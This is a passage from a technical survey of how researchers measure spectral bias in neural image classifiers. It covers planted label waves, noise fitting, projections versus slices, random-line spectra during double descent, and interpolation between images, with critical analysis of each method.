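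The dip alone does not show that the network learned a wave. Rahaman and colleagues mention that Devansh Arpit and colleagues had already seen a similar dip with label noise drawn independently for each image. A network can only memorise such noise. Validation loss on true labels rises whether the network learns a wave or memorises independent noise.

The units of k are also uncertain. Most MNIST digits have a norm between about 7 and 12 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the formula is read as printed, a wave with k = 0.5 is negative for nearly all of them and mostly shifts every label in the same direction. A network learns a constant shift very quickly, so the best validation loss should have risen sharply as β grew, but at k = 0.5 it barely rose. Rahaman and colleagues probably counted k in cycles, as they do elsewhere in the paper, or scaled the images differently. If k is in cycles,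 the wave completes about half a cycle over this range of norms at k = 0.1 and about five at k = 1.

They offer two reasons why a network would learn high-frequency waves late. First, these waves have steep slopes, which need large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training. In their one-dimensional experiments, the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. Second, their formula for the Fourier transform of a ReLU network implies that the error at frequency k changes at a rate that falls off as a power of k. In 784 dimensions, that power law may hold only at frequencies far above any planted here, so this second argument supports the result only loosely.

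### From two classes to ten

Adding a sine to a 0 or 1 works with squared error, but it can produce targets below 0 or above 1, which are not probabilities. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted the method to ten classes and cross-entropy loss by means of *label smoothing*, a common technique that takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes. Normally the amount is the same for every image. Here it follows a wave:

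S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf(|x| − r)))

where r is the average norm of the training images, f is the frequency in cycles per unit of norm, and α is at most 0.5, which keeps S between 0 and 1. If y is the original label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and M is the number of classes, the new label is

ȳ = (1 − S(x)) y + S(x)/M

For an image of a cat with S = 0.5, the new label gives 0.55 to "cat" and 0.05 to each of the nine other classes. With S = 0 the label is unchanged, and with S = 1 every class gets 0.1. The correct class keeps the highest probability unless S is 1, so the wave changes the network's confidence but not the boundaries between classes.

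After each stage of training, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues calculated the loss on the validation images twice, once with the original labels and once with labels smoothed by the same S. They define

noise fitting = clean validation loss − noisy validation loss

and summarise each training run by the lowest value that this difference reaches. They take a higher minimum to mean that the network learns the wave more readily.

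The experiment used six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10: two WideResNets, three networks with Shake-Shake regularisation, and a PyramidNet. The planted wave's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.1. Training lasted 250 epochs and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of the images.

### What noise fitting responds to

The difference between the two losses is easiest to understand with squared error and the target of Rahaman and colleagues. Suppose that the network has learned the digits perfectly, along with a fraction a of the wave. The clean loss is then a²β²/2 and the noisy loss is (1 − a)²β²/2, so

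noise fitting = β²(a − ½)

Noise fitting rises linearly with how much of the wave the network has learned, from −β²/2 for none of it to +β²/2 for all of it. If a network memorises the altered training labels without learning the wave, its errors on new images are unrelated to the wave, and noise fitting stays at −β²/2. Noise fitting can therefore distinguish learning the wave from memorising the labels, which the dip in clean validation loss cannot do.

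With cross-entropy the result is less clean. The clean loss on an image is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and the noisy loss is −(1 − S) log p_y − (S/M) Σ log p_m. Subtracting, and writing the log probabilities in terms of the logits z, leaves

noise fitting = −average of S(x) (z_y − z̄)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z̄ is the average of all M logits. So noise fitting depends on two things: how far the correct class is ahead overall, and whether that lead shrinks where S is large. Only the second has to do with the wave.

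For ten classes, α = 0.5 and images spread evenly over the wave's cycle, some simple cases give:

| Network's output on validation images | Noise fitting |
|---|---|
| equal probability for every class | 0 |
| 0.55 for the correct class on every image | −1.08 |
| confidence that follows the wave exactly | −0.60 |
| 0.30 for the correct class on every image | −0.61 |

Noise fitting starts near its value in the first row. It falls towards −1.08 as the network learns the classes, then rises to −0.60 if the network also learns the wave. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues observed this dip. A WideResNet of width 32, trained with f = 0.04, began to fit the wave at roughly epoch 150.

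The minimum over training loses some of this information. A network that learns the classes, reaches −1.08 and learns the wave a hundred epochs later has the same minimum as one that never learns the wave. The minimum mostly shows whether the network learned the wave before or after it became confident about the classes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues saw this with PyramidNet, where stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) clearly delayed the dips, but the minima were similar.

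The last two rows of the table show that a low-confidence network that has not learned the wave can score almost the same as a network that has. At f = 0, S is the same for every image, and a network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly scores −1.08, as if it had not learned the wave. Scores are therefore comparable only when the waves vary a good deal across the data set and the networks are about equally confident. Scores also scale with α, and the paper gives a permitted range for α but not the value used.

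### Results for six networks

All six networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. At intermediate frequencies, the minimum noise fitting fell as the frequency rose. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that modern convolutional networks have a spectral bias on photographs too.

The experiment uses very low frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues rescale pixel values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 55, and most norms lie between about 30 and 80. Over this range, the wave completes about two cycles at f = 0.04 and about five at f = 0.1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, these frequencies correspond to κ = 1 and κ = 2.5. The test wave with κ = 10 has four times the highest frequency in the experiment.

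Wider networks learned the wave more readily. At f = 0.039, the minimum noise fitting rose with width among both the WideResNets and the Shake-Shake networks. Differences in confidence probably don't explain this, because the wider networks were slightly more accurate without planted waves (90.2% against 89.4% for the WideResNets), and a larger lead for the correct class would lower noise fitting. Stronger weight decay slowed the learning of high-frequency waves in all six networks, which fits the argument that high frequencies need large weights.

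Each point in these graphs comes from a single training run, and the label-smoothing results have no error bars. This matters near the limit of what a network can learn. The main example of a network fitting the wave is the WideResNet of width 32 at f = 0.04, yet the appendix lists the same network at the same frequency among three that fail. The network may have fitted the wave only partly, or two runs may have given different results. Repeating each run a few times would show which explanation is right and whether small differences between neighbouring frequencies are real.

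### A wave that depends only on the norm

A radial wave depends on only a single number, the image's norm. To learn the wave, a network has to compute the norm and then an oscillating function of it. If the network fails, either step could be the reason.

Rahaman and colleagues chose a radial wave because it oscillates along all spatial directions at once, in the sense that it oscillates along every line from the origin. Near any particular image, it oscillates only along the line to the origin. For a CIFAR-10 image with a norm of 55 and f = 0.04, moving 10 units directly away from the origin covers 0.4 of a cycle. Moving 10 units at right angles to that line raises the norm by only 0.9, or 0.036 of a cycle. A photograph of a frog and one of a truck can therefore be very far apart and still get exactly the same S if their norms are equal.

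The slowest waves serve as a partial control. They rise almost steadily with the norm across most of the data set, and the networks learned them almost immediately, so the networks can evidently compute the norm at least roughly. Faster waves require a more precise norm. At f = 0.1, an error of 5 units turns a crest into a trough. Even a single network could therefore fit the noise less as frequency rises either because the wave oscillates faster or because fitting it requires a more precise norm.

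Comparisons between architectures are more vulnerable to this problem. As an extreme case, suppose a classifier first rescales each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a common preprocessing step. Every CIFAR-10 image then has a norm of √3072, so the network cannot learn a wave of any frequency in the original norm. The network could still oscillate rapidly between images, and a low score would come entirely from the preprocessing.

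Two papers report smaller dips in networks that multiply internal values together, which affects how the dips are interpreted. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the experiment of Rahaman and colleagues on the digits 3 and 8, comparing the ordinary network with one that has an added multiplicative layer. The two networks did equally well on unaltered labels. With planted waves, the multiplicative network's dips were visibly smaller at frequencies of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and negligible at 0.1 and 0.2. Adding more multiplicative layers reduced the dips further. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) also finds smaller dips at 0.3 and 0.5 for networks with multiplicative interactions of degree three, six and nine.

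Both papers attribute the smaller dip to faster learning of high frequencies. But the squared norm is the sum of each pixel multiplied by itself, so a network with multiplicative layers can compute it more easily, which could also explain the smaller dip. The MNIST result alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* has better evidence for the first, from one-dimensional inputs. Multiplicative layers also speed up the learning of sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles in that setting, which doesn't involve the norm of an image.

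One remedy is to plant waves that do not depend on the norm. Rahaman and colleagues report that the key trends persisted when they used waves along the principal directions of the data. This is a useful check, but they give the result only in a footnote, without figures. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues replace |x| with V·x, where V is any unit vector. They use this form to plant waves along Fourier-basis images, each of which is a pattern with a single image frequency. For regression problems with two and three inputs, Hong and colleagues plant products such as 0.2 sin(2πkx₁) sin(2πkx₂). Such a product is a sum of two plane waves of equal frequency, so its position in the spectrum is known exactly.

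### Retraining and altered labels

Even with an ideal choice of wave, the method measures how easily a network learns a wave planted in its labels, not the spectrum of a normally trained classifier. It cannot be applied to the two test classifiers, with s = 1 and s = 100, because they are fixed functions with nothing left to train. Even if two networks had learned these functions from ordinary labels, planting waves would mean retraining both on different labels, and the results would describe the new functions.

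A network that can learn a high frequency won't necessarily use it when the labels don't require it. The results of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest this. They found that wider networks learned the planted wave more readily, but when they sampled normally trained classifiers along lines between images, the more accurate ones varied more slowly between images of the same class.

Each frequency also requires a new training run for each network. Testing 20 frequencies on six networks takes 120 runs, which is manageable for CIFAR-10 but requires a lot of compute for large models. Researchers cannot apply the method to a published model if they have only its weights.

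Data augmentation is a further difficulty because it can change the task as well as the network. Brightening or cropping an image changes its norm, though flipping it does not. If each augmented image keeps the original's label, the same norm comes with different values of S and the wave partly averages out. If augmentation shifts norms randomly with a standard deviation of 5, the effective wave has about 45% of its amplitude at f = 0.04 and less than 1% at f = 0.1. The network would seem to have become worse at learning high frequencies, when the wave had largely vanished from its labels. If S is instead recalculated for each augmented image, the wave keeps its full size, but the network is trained on it at many more points, which may make it easier to learn.

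Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge the problems of retraining and interaction with the training data. They left augmentation out of the label-wave experiments. To study its effects, they sampled the outputs of trained classifiers along lines, which doesn't require altering the labels.

### Label waves since 2022

No label-wave experiment on a newer kind of image classifier, such as a vision transformer, appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) leaves to future work whether vision transformers share the spectral bias of convolutional networks, and speculates that the bias may be weaker in transformers.

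Researchers have continued to use planted waves for regression. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) adds a mixture of fast waves to the training targets of networks with sine activations, which learn a signal sampled on a regular grid. All the waves lie above the highest frequency the grid can represent. With the proposed starting weights, the training loss stayed much larger but the error on the clean signal was lower, so the network had left much of the planted noise unlearned. However, because of aliasing, each wave takes the same values on the grid as some slower wave, so the planted noise was less purely high-frequency than the description suggests. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) reuses the other test of Rahaman and colleagues, a sum of sine waves in one dimension, to show that a new loss function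 helps a network learn the faster waves.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment on images, which used random labels. Ordinary ReLU networks fitted randomised MNIST training labels more efficiently than Kolmogorov–Arnold networks built only from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. Random labels have no single frequency, and a network can fit them only by memorising, so the result is weak evidence about which waves either network would learn.

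*Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) estimates the smoothness of CIFAR-10 classifiers, including a vision transformer, at several scales by probing them after training. When the measurement was repeated with different random probes, the main result varied 25 to 48 times less within one trained network than between networks. Repeating these probes takes little compute because they leave the network unchanged, whereas repeating a label-wave measurement means training the network again.

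## Probing along a single direction

Researchers can also probe a trained classifier along a single direction of input space. The Fourier transform is then one-dimensional, and about a hundred samples are enough to compute it. Researchers use two methods, which are easy to confuse. *Projection* reduces each image in a data set to its coordinate along the chosen direction and transforms the labels or outputs as a function of that coordinate. *Slicing* moves one image along a straight line and transforms the classifier's outputs at evenly spaced points on the line. Both methods produce a plot of amplitude against frequency, but the plots show different parts of the full spectrum.

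### Projections and slices

Choose a unit vector p. The projection of f onto p adds up f over all points that have the same coordinate t:

P(t) = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with p·x = t

Its one-dimensional transform is

∫ P(t) exp(−iωt) dt = ∫ f(x) exp(−iω p·x) dx = f̂(ωp)

because integrating over t, after integrating over everything perpendicular to p, covers the whole space once. This result is the projection-slice theorem. A projection gives exact values of f̂, but only on one line through the origin of frequency space. (The "slice" in the theorem's name is that line, not a slice of the classifier.) CT scanners rely on the theorem: each X-ray measurement is a projection of the body, and projections at many angles fill in the whole transform.

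For a slice, start at an image x₀ and move in the direction of a unit vector v, so that g(t) = f(x₀ + tv). Writing f as a sum of waves gives

g(t) = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ f̂(k) exp(i k·x₀) exp(i(k·v)t) dk

Each wave k appears on the line as a wave of frequency k·v. Collecting all the waves that share the same k·v gives the transform of the slice:

ĝ(ω) = (2π)¹⁻ᵈ ∫ f̂(k) exp(i k·x₀) dk, over all k with k·v = ω

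Each point of a slice's spectrum combines f̂ over a hyperplane of frequencies. The factor exp(i k·x₀) depends on the starting point x₀, so waves that cancel on one line may reinforce each other on another. Averaging |ĝ(ω)|² over all parallel lines removes this interference and leaves the energy |f̂(k)|² summed over the hyperplane.

For f(x₁, x₂) = cos 10x₂, projecting onto the x₁ axis integrates the wave over x₂, which cancels it completely. Slicing along the diagonal gives cos 7.07t, which has the same amplitude but a lower frequency. In general, a wave with wave vector k has frequency |k·v| along a unit direction v, and this is at most |k|. A frequency ω on a slice therefore proves that f contains frequencies of at least ω, but f can still have high frequencies when a slice is smooth.

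The two operations differ most for ReLU networks. A projection onto a random direction would have almost no high-frequency content because of the 1/|k|ᵈ⁺¹ decay. A slice in the same direction is a piecewise linear function of one variable, and its spectrum falls only as 1/ω².

### How a random direction lowers the frequency

On a slice, the test wave becomes

cos(κ u·x₀ + κ(u·v)t)

which has frequency κ|u·v|. If v is a random unit vector, its d squared components add up to one, so each averages 1/d. The same holds for its component along u, and |u·v| is therefore typically about 1/√d. A random slice lowers the frequency by a factor of about 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

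On CIFAR-10, the wave with κ = 10 has a typical frequency of 0.18 on a random slice, so it completes one cycle every 35 units. That is farther than the typical distance of 20 between two images. Moving that far in a random direction would change a typical pixel by 0.63, and little of the photograph would remain. A slice that stays close to a photograph therefore has to be short, and in a window of length 1 the κ = 10 wave completes about 0.03 of a cycle. A wave that completes a full cycle in that window has a κ of about 350, and its crests are 0.018 apart along its own direction. The fastest wave that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues planted in the labels had κ = 2.5.

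Random slices also make the test classifier's output seem to change more gradually. With s = 100, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 0.044 units perpendicular to the boundary, but over 2.4 units along a typical random slice. Moving an image half a unit in a random direction reaches the boundary only if the image starts within about 0.009 units of it.

### Frequencies along the first principal component

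The projection method goes back to Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*. They chose the first principal component, which is the leading principal direction of the training images. Xu (2018), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions*, sets out the steps: subtract the average image, find the principal direction, compute each image's coordinate along it, and rescale the coordinates to run from 0 to 1. The coordinates are not evenly spaced, so the ordinary DFT does not apply. A non-uniform version puts each image's own coordinate in the exponent:

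ŷ_k = (1/n) Σ yᵢ exp(−2πi k p·xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one entry of the label of image i. Replacing yᵢ with the network's output hᵢ gives ĥ_k, and the relative error at frequency k is |ĥ_k − ŷ_k| / |ŷ_k|. Xu, Zhang and Xiao track this error only at peaks of the label spectrum, because the limited range of the data distorts the other frequencies.

Their 2018 experiments used 10,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, squared error, and both fully connected and convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, a tanh network of the same size as in their filtering experiments reached 96% test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected ReLU network reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 72% on the test images. In all these experiments, the error fell first at the lowest selected frequencies and later at higher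 ones. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other outputs and other directions. They still consider the evidence insufficient because nobody can check every informative direction, so they added the filtering method.

The sum ŷ_k is the Fourier transform of the labels multiplied by the density of the images, so it is not quite f̂ along a line. It depends only on how many images lie at each coordinate and on their average label. If 20% of the images at some coordinate are ships, the sum is the same whichever 20% they are.

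This helps to explain why low frequencies dominate the label spectrum. If someone shuffled the labels of ten equally common classes, the average label would be about 0.1 at every coordinate, and the transform would be about 0.1 times that of the density. If the density is a smooth bump, its transform is large only at low frequencies. At frequencies where the density contributes nothing, only sampling noise remains, with a typical size of √(0.1/n), or about 0.001 for 60,000 images. To reproduce that noise, a network has to fit the labels of individual images.

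A network that outputs 0.1 for every image would have no error at k = 0 and a relative error of about 0.95 at those high frequencies. Part of the low-to-high order therefore comes from the measurement itself, much as it does with the filter. The intermediate peaks are better evidence because the average label varies with the coordinate at those frequencies.

### Aliasing and large starting weights

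Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, use the same method to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. Their first example is one-dimensional, with sin 6x as the target. Of the 65 training points, 30 lie where sin 6x nearly equals sin x or sin 3x, so the transform of the training data contains a strong low frequency that the target lacks. The network first learned something close to sin x, which raised its test loss, and learned sin 6x much later. With 65 evenly spaced points, the delay disappeared.

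Irregular sampling can therefore create low frequencies in a projection. Xu and colleagues had found the same for the parity of ten bits when they transformed 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training images alone gave almost the same dominant low frequencies as the training and test images together, so aliasing probably doesn't explain the large coefficients there.

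Zhou and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. With ordinary starting weights, the low frequencies converged first, and training and test accuracy rose together. With starting weights eight times larger, the network's output began with far more energy than the labels, the low frequencies did not converge first, and test accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy. The runs also used different training algorithms (plain stochastic gradient descent for the ordinary weights, Adam for the large ones), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. But Xu, Zhang and Xiao had already found in one dimension that a network with large starting weights keeps much of its initial high-frequency fluctuation after it has fitted the training data.

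### Random lines around training images

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, use slices instead. They consider a projection of the whole data set inaccurate because the images are so sparse, and look at how a network varies close to each image. For an image x they draw a random unit vector v and evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points between x − 0.5v and x + 0.5v, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They take the DFT of each logit and average its squared size over the classes and over 500 images, which gives an energy A_k for each index k. The result is the logarithm of each index's share:

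R_k = log(A_k / Σ_j A_j)

R_k is calculated from logits instead of probabilities so that the network's confidence does not affect it. Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves R_k unchanged. The calculation also works on unlabelled images.

They looked for changes during *epoch-wise double descent*, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. To strengthen the effect, they shuffled the labels of 10% of the training images. They trained two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and VGG, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). They trained each network for 1,000 epochs with data augmentation and calculated R_k at every epoch, using newly drawn images and directions each time.

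Training went through three phases. At first, the test error dropped quickly while the networks' predictions still disagreed with most of the shuffled labels, and low frequencies dominated. Then the networks began to memorise the shuffled labels, the test error rose a little, and the share of high frequencies grew rapidly. Finally, that share began to shrink around the epoch when the test error started to fall again, although the networks continued to memorise the shuffled labels. Late in training, the ResNets had relatively less high-frequency energy than the VGG networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why residual connections, which the VGG networks lack, improve performance.

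R_k might also reveal the second descent without a test set because, unlike the error, it changed in nearly the same way on training and test images. Over five runs of each combination of data set, network and noise level (10% or 20%), the epoch at which R_k peaked had a correlation of 0.88 with the epoch at which the test error peaked, and 0.92 with the epoch at which the networks memorised shuffled labels fastest. The experiments showed no direct connection between R_k and the epoch at which overfitting begins, which would have been more useful for deciding when to stop training.

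The correlation of 0.88 was computed across data sets and architectures that learn at different speeds. If everything happens earlier on one data set than on another, almost any two milestones of training will be correlated across them. Computing the correlation separately for each combination of data set and architecture would be a stricter test. A separate experiment with ResNet18 networks of different widths gives some support for a link, since the peaks of the spectrum and of the test error moved together as the width changed.

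### Slopes that look like high frequencies

Moving 0.5 in a random direction changes a typical CIFAR-10 pixel by 0.009, or about two of its 256 brightness levels. Over such a small range, the logits could be nearly straight lines. The DFT of a sloped line is nonzero at high indices even though the line doesn't oscillate. This effect, called *spectral leakage*, occurs because the DFT treats the samples as one period of a repeating pattern, so a slope becomes a sawtooth with a jump where the end meets the beginning. For a straight line sampled at 128 points, index 1 has 61% of the energy in indices 1 to 64, and indices 10 to 64 have 6%.

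Leakage matters most at high indices, because the energy from the jump between the window's two ends falls as 1/k², while the energy from a crease inside the window falls as 1/k⁴. Unless a slice has many sharp creases, its high-index energy mostly reflects the difference between the logit's values at the two ends. In a short window that difference is proportional to the slope along v, and the average squared slope over random directions is |∇f|²/d. The high-index energy may therefore measure much the same thing as the logit's response to a small amount of Gaussian noise, which depends on the average squared gradient.

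The two test functions show how this affects the result. Averaged over random slices on CIFAR-10, the test wave with κ = 10 has 99.7% of its energy at index 0 and 0.27% elsewhere. With κ = 100, about 20% is elsewhere. The test classifier's logit, s w·x, has no oscillation at all, but for images at a distance D from the boundary the share outside index 0 is

1 / (12dD²)

For D = 0.1 this share is also 0.27%, spread over the indices in almost the same way as for the κ = 10 wave. The steepness s cancels out. If images move from 0.1 to 0.2 away from the boundary, the share falls to a quarter of its value, and R_k would appear to show high frequencies diminishing even though the function never had any. Part of the late decline could therefore be due to the training images ending up farther from the boundaries.

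This last argument assumes that the total in R_k includes index 0. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the range of the sum. If it starts at index 1, every straight slice gives the same R_k, so any changes in R_k come from bends. In either case, subtracting the straight line through the first and last samples before taking the DFT would remove most of the leakage. Reporting A_k alongside R_k would show whether the high-frequency energy shrinks or only its share of the total.

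### On and off the data manifold

Zhang and colleagues assume that natural images lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and explain the decline by distinguishing directions along this surface from directions off it. Memorising a wrong label creates a narrow spike in the network's output along the manifold, which requires high frequencies. Off the manifold, the training data constrain the network much less and its output can become flatter, which might help with test images that the training images do not cover. A random direction in thousands of dimensions points almost entirely off the manifold, so the random slices would mainly show this flattening.

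One test of the idea used a toy problem in three dimensions. The data lay on two perpendicular line segments that did not meet, one for each class. Each segment had 51 training points, and one of the 102 points had the wrong label. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons was trained on these points, and a DFT was taken along the segment with the wrong label and along a line crossing it at right angles. On the segment, high frequencies kept growing as the network memorised the wrong label. On the crossing line, the spectrum shifted towards low frequencies after the network had memorised the label. Accuracy fell slightly on the segment and kept rising on the crossing line.

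The toy problem shows that the two spectra can change in opposite directions in one network. It is a less convincing model of the empty space around images, because the crossing line runs parallel to the other class's segment and only 0.35 units from it. Training data probably influence the output there more than they would on a random line in 3,072 dimensions.

Real data manifolds are also curved, which complicates what frequency means along them. Along a curve γ(z), a wave with frequency vector k has the local frequency k·γ′(z), which depends on the curve's shape and speed as well as on k. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on signals with 20 to 200 cycles along flower-shaped curves in the plane. The networks learned the high-frequency components more easily when the curve had more petals, because a curve that swings back and forth can cross the same low-frequency wave many times.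 A network could therefore have high frequencies along the data manifold without comparably high frequencies in the full input space.

### Later measurements of sensitivity

Several later papers test related claims by measuring sensitivity to the input instead of repeating the DFT along random lines. The closest is *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, by Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022). They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the labels wrong, and measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at each training point. In networks large enough to fit every label, the average gradient norm rose and fell during training, as did the test error. ResNet18 networks trained with augmentation and a different algorithm behaved similarly.

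The gradient of the loss can shrink even when the logits become steeper. For the test classifier, this gradient is s(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. For an image 0.1 from the boundary, it falls from 2.7 at s = 10 to 0.005 at s = 100. The result of Gamba and colleagues therefore only partly supports a decline in the high frequencies of the logits themselves.

In the same paper, Gamba and colleagues measured the loss along paths made by removing fine detail from an image in small steps, which should stay close to the data manifold. Large networks had a flat loss along these paths even around wrongly labelled images, whereas in the toy problem high frequencies kept growing along the data. Both results could be right if a wrong label forms a bump that is wide compared with these short paths but narrow compared with the distance between images. They also trained networks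 of different sizes on entirely random labels. Sharpness again peaked near the size at which a network could just fit its labels and fell for larger networks, but test accuracy stayed near chance, so a smoother function does not by itself produce a second descent.

Other work varies the size of the network instead of the length of training. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) measures the sensitivity of the network's function, rather than its loss, around training points. This sensitivity increases with network size until the network can just fit the training set, then decreases, and it is closely correlated with the test error. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) finds a similar peak in the Boolean mean dimension, which is essentially the average order of a function's Fourier coefficients over bits, weighted by energy. Networks that were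 more robust to adversarial attacks had a lower mean dimension. These results make a rise and fall in sensitivity more credible, but they don't show that it happens during a single training run.

Epoch-wise double descent also has explanations that do not involve function frequency. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) attributes it to features that a network learns at different speeds. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) finds that a network's bias toward texture or shape also reverses during training, in step with the test error. This reversal still occurred without label noise, when the test error showed no double descent, so training may pass through distinct phases even when the test error does not show them.

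### Learning order and the network's own spectrum

The rise and fall of high frequencies does not directly contradict the low-to-high order that Xu and colleagues report. They compare a network's outputs with the labels at each frequency to see where the error shrinks first. R_k is computed without labels and describes only the network's output, mostly at inputs that no training image constrains. A network could match the labels in strict order from low to high frequencies while its output between the training images became rougher and then smoother. Low frequencies also come before high ones in the first two phases that Zhang and colleagues describe.

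Their finding does challenge the broader idea that a network's function only becomes more complex as training continues. The evidence for a late decline in R_k is fairly good, since the decline appeared in two families of networks on three data sets. It is less certain that R_k measures oscillation, because slopes and distances from the boundary also affect it.

The order in which a network learns frequencies may also change during training. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* reports that the exceptions to the low-to-high order occur while the training error is still noticeable, and that low-frequency components typically converge faster once the error is extremely small.

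## Sampling the classifier between two images

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measure function frequency along lines from one photograph to another, a method they call linear interpolation. Each line has a real image at both ends and runs in a direction in which images differ. A random line, by contrast, leaves the photographs almost immediately, and even a fast wave appears to vary slowly along it. Unlike adding waves to the labels, linear interpolation requires no retraining.

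### The procedure

Take two validation images x₀ and x₁ and blend them:

x_λ = (1 − λ) x₀ + λ x₁

As λ goes from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the first image fades into the second. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues keep neighbouring blends a fixed distance apart, 1 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet, after rescaling pixel values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer paths therefore have more samples, and most have 50 to 100. At each blend they record the network's probability for every class. If p_t[m] is the probability of class m at sample t, its DFT is

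P_f[m] = Σ_t p_t[m] exp(−2πi f t)

where f is in cycles per sample. They average the sizes |P_f[m]| over the classes and report the share of the total that lies above f = 0.05, which means waves shorter than 20 samples. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, this threshold corresponds to a frequency of about 1.3 along the path. Per unit of distance, the ImageNet threshold is seven times lower, so the shares for the two data sets are not comparable.

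| | Same-class paths | Different-class paths |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 for each of 10 classes (2,000) | 200 for each of 45 pairs of classes (9,000) |
| ImageNet | 50 for each of 1,000 classes (50,000) | 1,000, with each class in exactly two |

One CIFAR-10 network has to classify between half a million and a million blends, which is still far less work than training it again.

As on any slice, each frequency on the path combines a whole hyperplane of frequencies from the full spectrum. The test wave completes κ u·(x₁ − x₀)/2π cycles between the two images, so the result depends on how much the images differ along u. For the brightness wave with κ = 10 and two CIFAR-10 images at the typical distance of 20, the path has about 80 samples. If the images' average brightness differs by 0.1, the wave completes 8.8 cycles, or 0.11 per sample, well above the threshold. Over the same distance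 in a random direction, the wave would typically complete about 0.6 of a cycle. A checkerboard wave with the same κ completes only 0.16 of a cycle if u·x differs by 0.1 between the images, and photographs vary little in that direction. The method is therefore much more sensitive to waves along low image frequencies than along high ones.

### A check with known waves

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues first tried the procedure on functions of known frequency. They replaced the network's output with the labels from their planted-wave experiments, in which a radial wave sets the confidence in the correct class. They used only same-class paths, so only the wave changed along each path. The share above the threshold increased as the wave's frequency rose from 0 to 0.05.

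This confirms that faster waves get higher scores, but not that the threshold separates slow waves from fast ones. The samples are one unit apart, and moving an image by one unit changes its norm by at most one unit, so a radial wave with a frequency of 0.05 never oscillates faster than 0.05 cycles per sample. Every wave in the check was therefore at or below the threshold. The share must have risen because of the way a DFT represents short, uneven waves, whose values at the two ends of the path usually differ.

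They also trained networks on planted waves and sampled them in the same way. Between frequencies of 0.035 and 0.04, networks trained on higher-frequency waves varied more smoothly along the paths because they had fitted those waves less well. This agrees with the noise-fitting results.

### Smoother within classes, rougher between them

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that during training on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class, in all six convolutional networks. Among the fully trained networks, whose test accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 95.8%, the more accurate ones also had a higher share between classes and a lower share within them.

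The same pattern appeared when they improved a network in other ways. More training images lowered the share within classes and slightly raised it between them. Three kinds of augmentation widened the gap between the two shares, and the gap grew more with the kinds that improved accuracy more. One of these was Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Mild Mixup, where most blends stay close to one of the originals, widened the gap or left it unchanged, but strong Mixup reduced both the gap and the accuracy.

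The last intervention was self-distillation. A teacher network trains with strong weight decay and stops early, and a student network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student was more accurate than the teacher, with a lower share within classes and a slightly higher share between them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compare the teacher to the filter engineers apply before sampling a signal to remove frequencies too high for the samples to capture.

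They conclude that a good classifier has sharp boundaries between classes and is smooth within each one. This would help explain why researchers disagree about whether accurate or robust models should be simple, since the answer could depend on which part of image space they examine.

The ImageNet results are less uniform. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested ten pretrained models, including ResNets, vision transformers and CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. The gap widened during training in all ten, and the share between classes rose. The share within classes fell for some models, such as the ResNets, and rose for others, such as the CoAtNets, but more slowly than the share between classes.

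They suggest this is because ImageNet classes are more varied. To test this, they used published scores that rate how typical each training image is of its class. For ResNet50, the ten classes with the highest share were internally diverse and the ten with the lowest were consistent. Most of the other models gave a similar result, but the two CoAtNets showed no clear relation. Diverse classes are usually harder to classify, so a network's confidence may differ more between two images from such a class. That could raise the share without any extra oscillation along the path.

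### A straight ramp looks like high frequency

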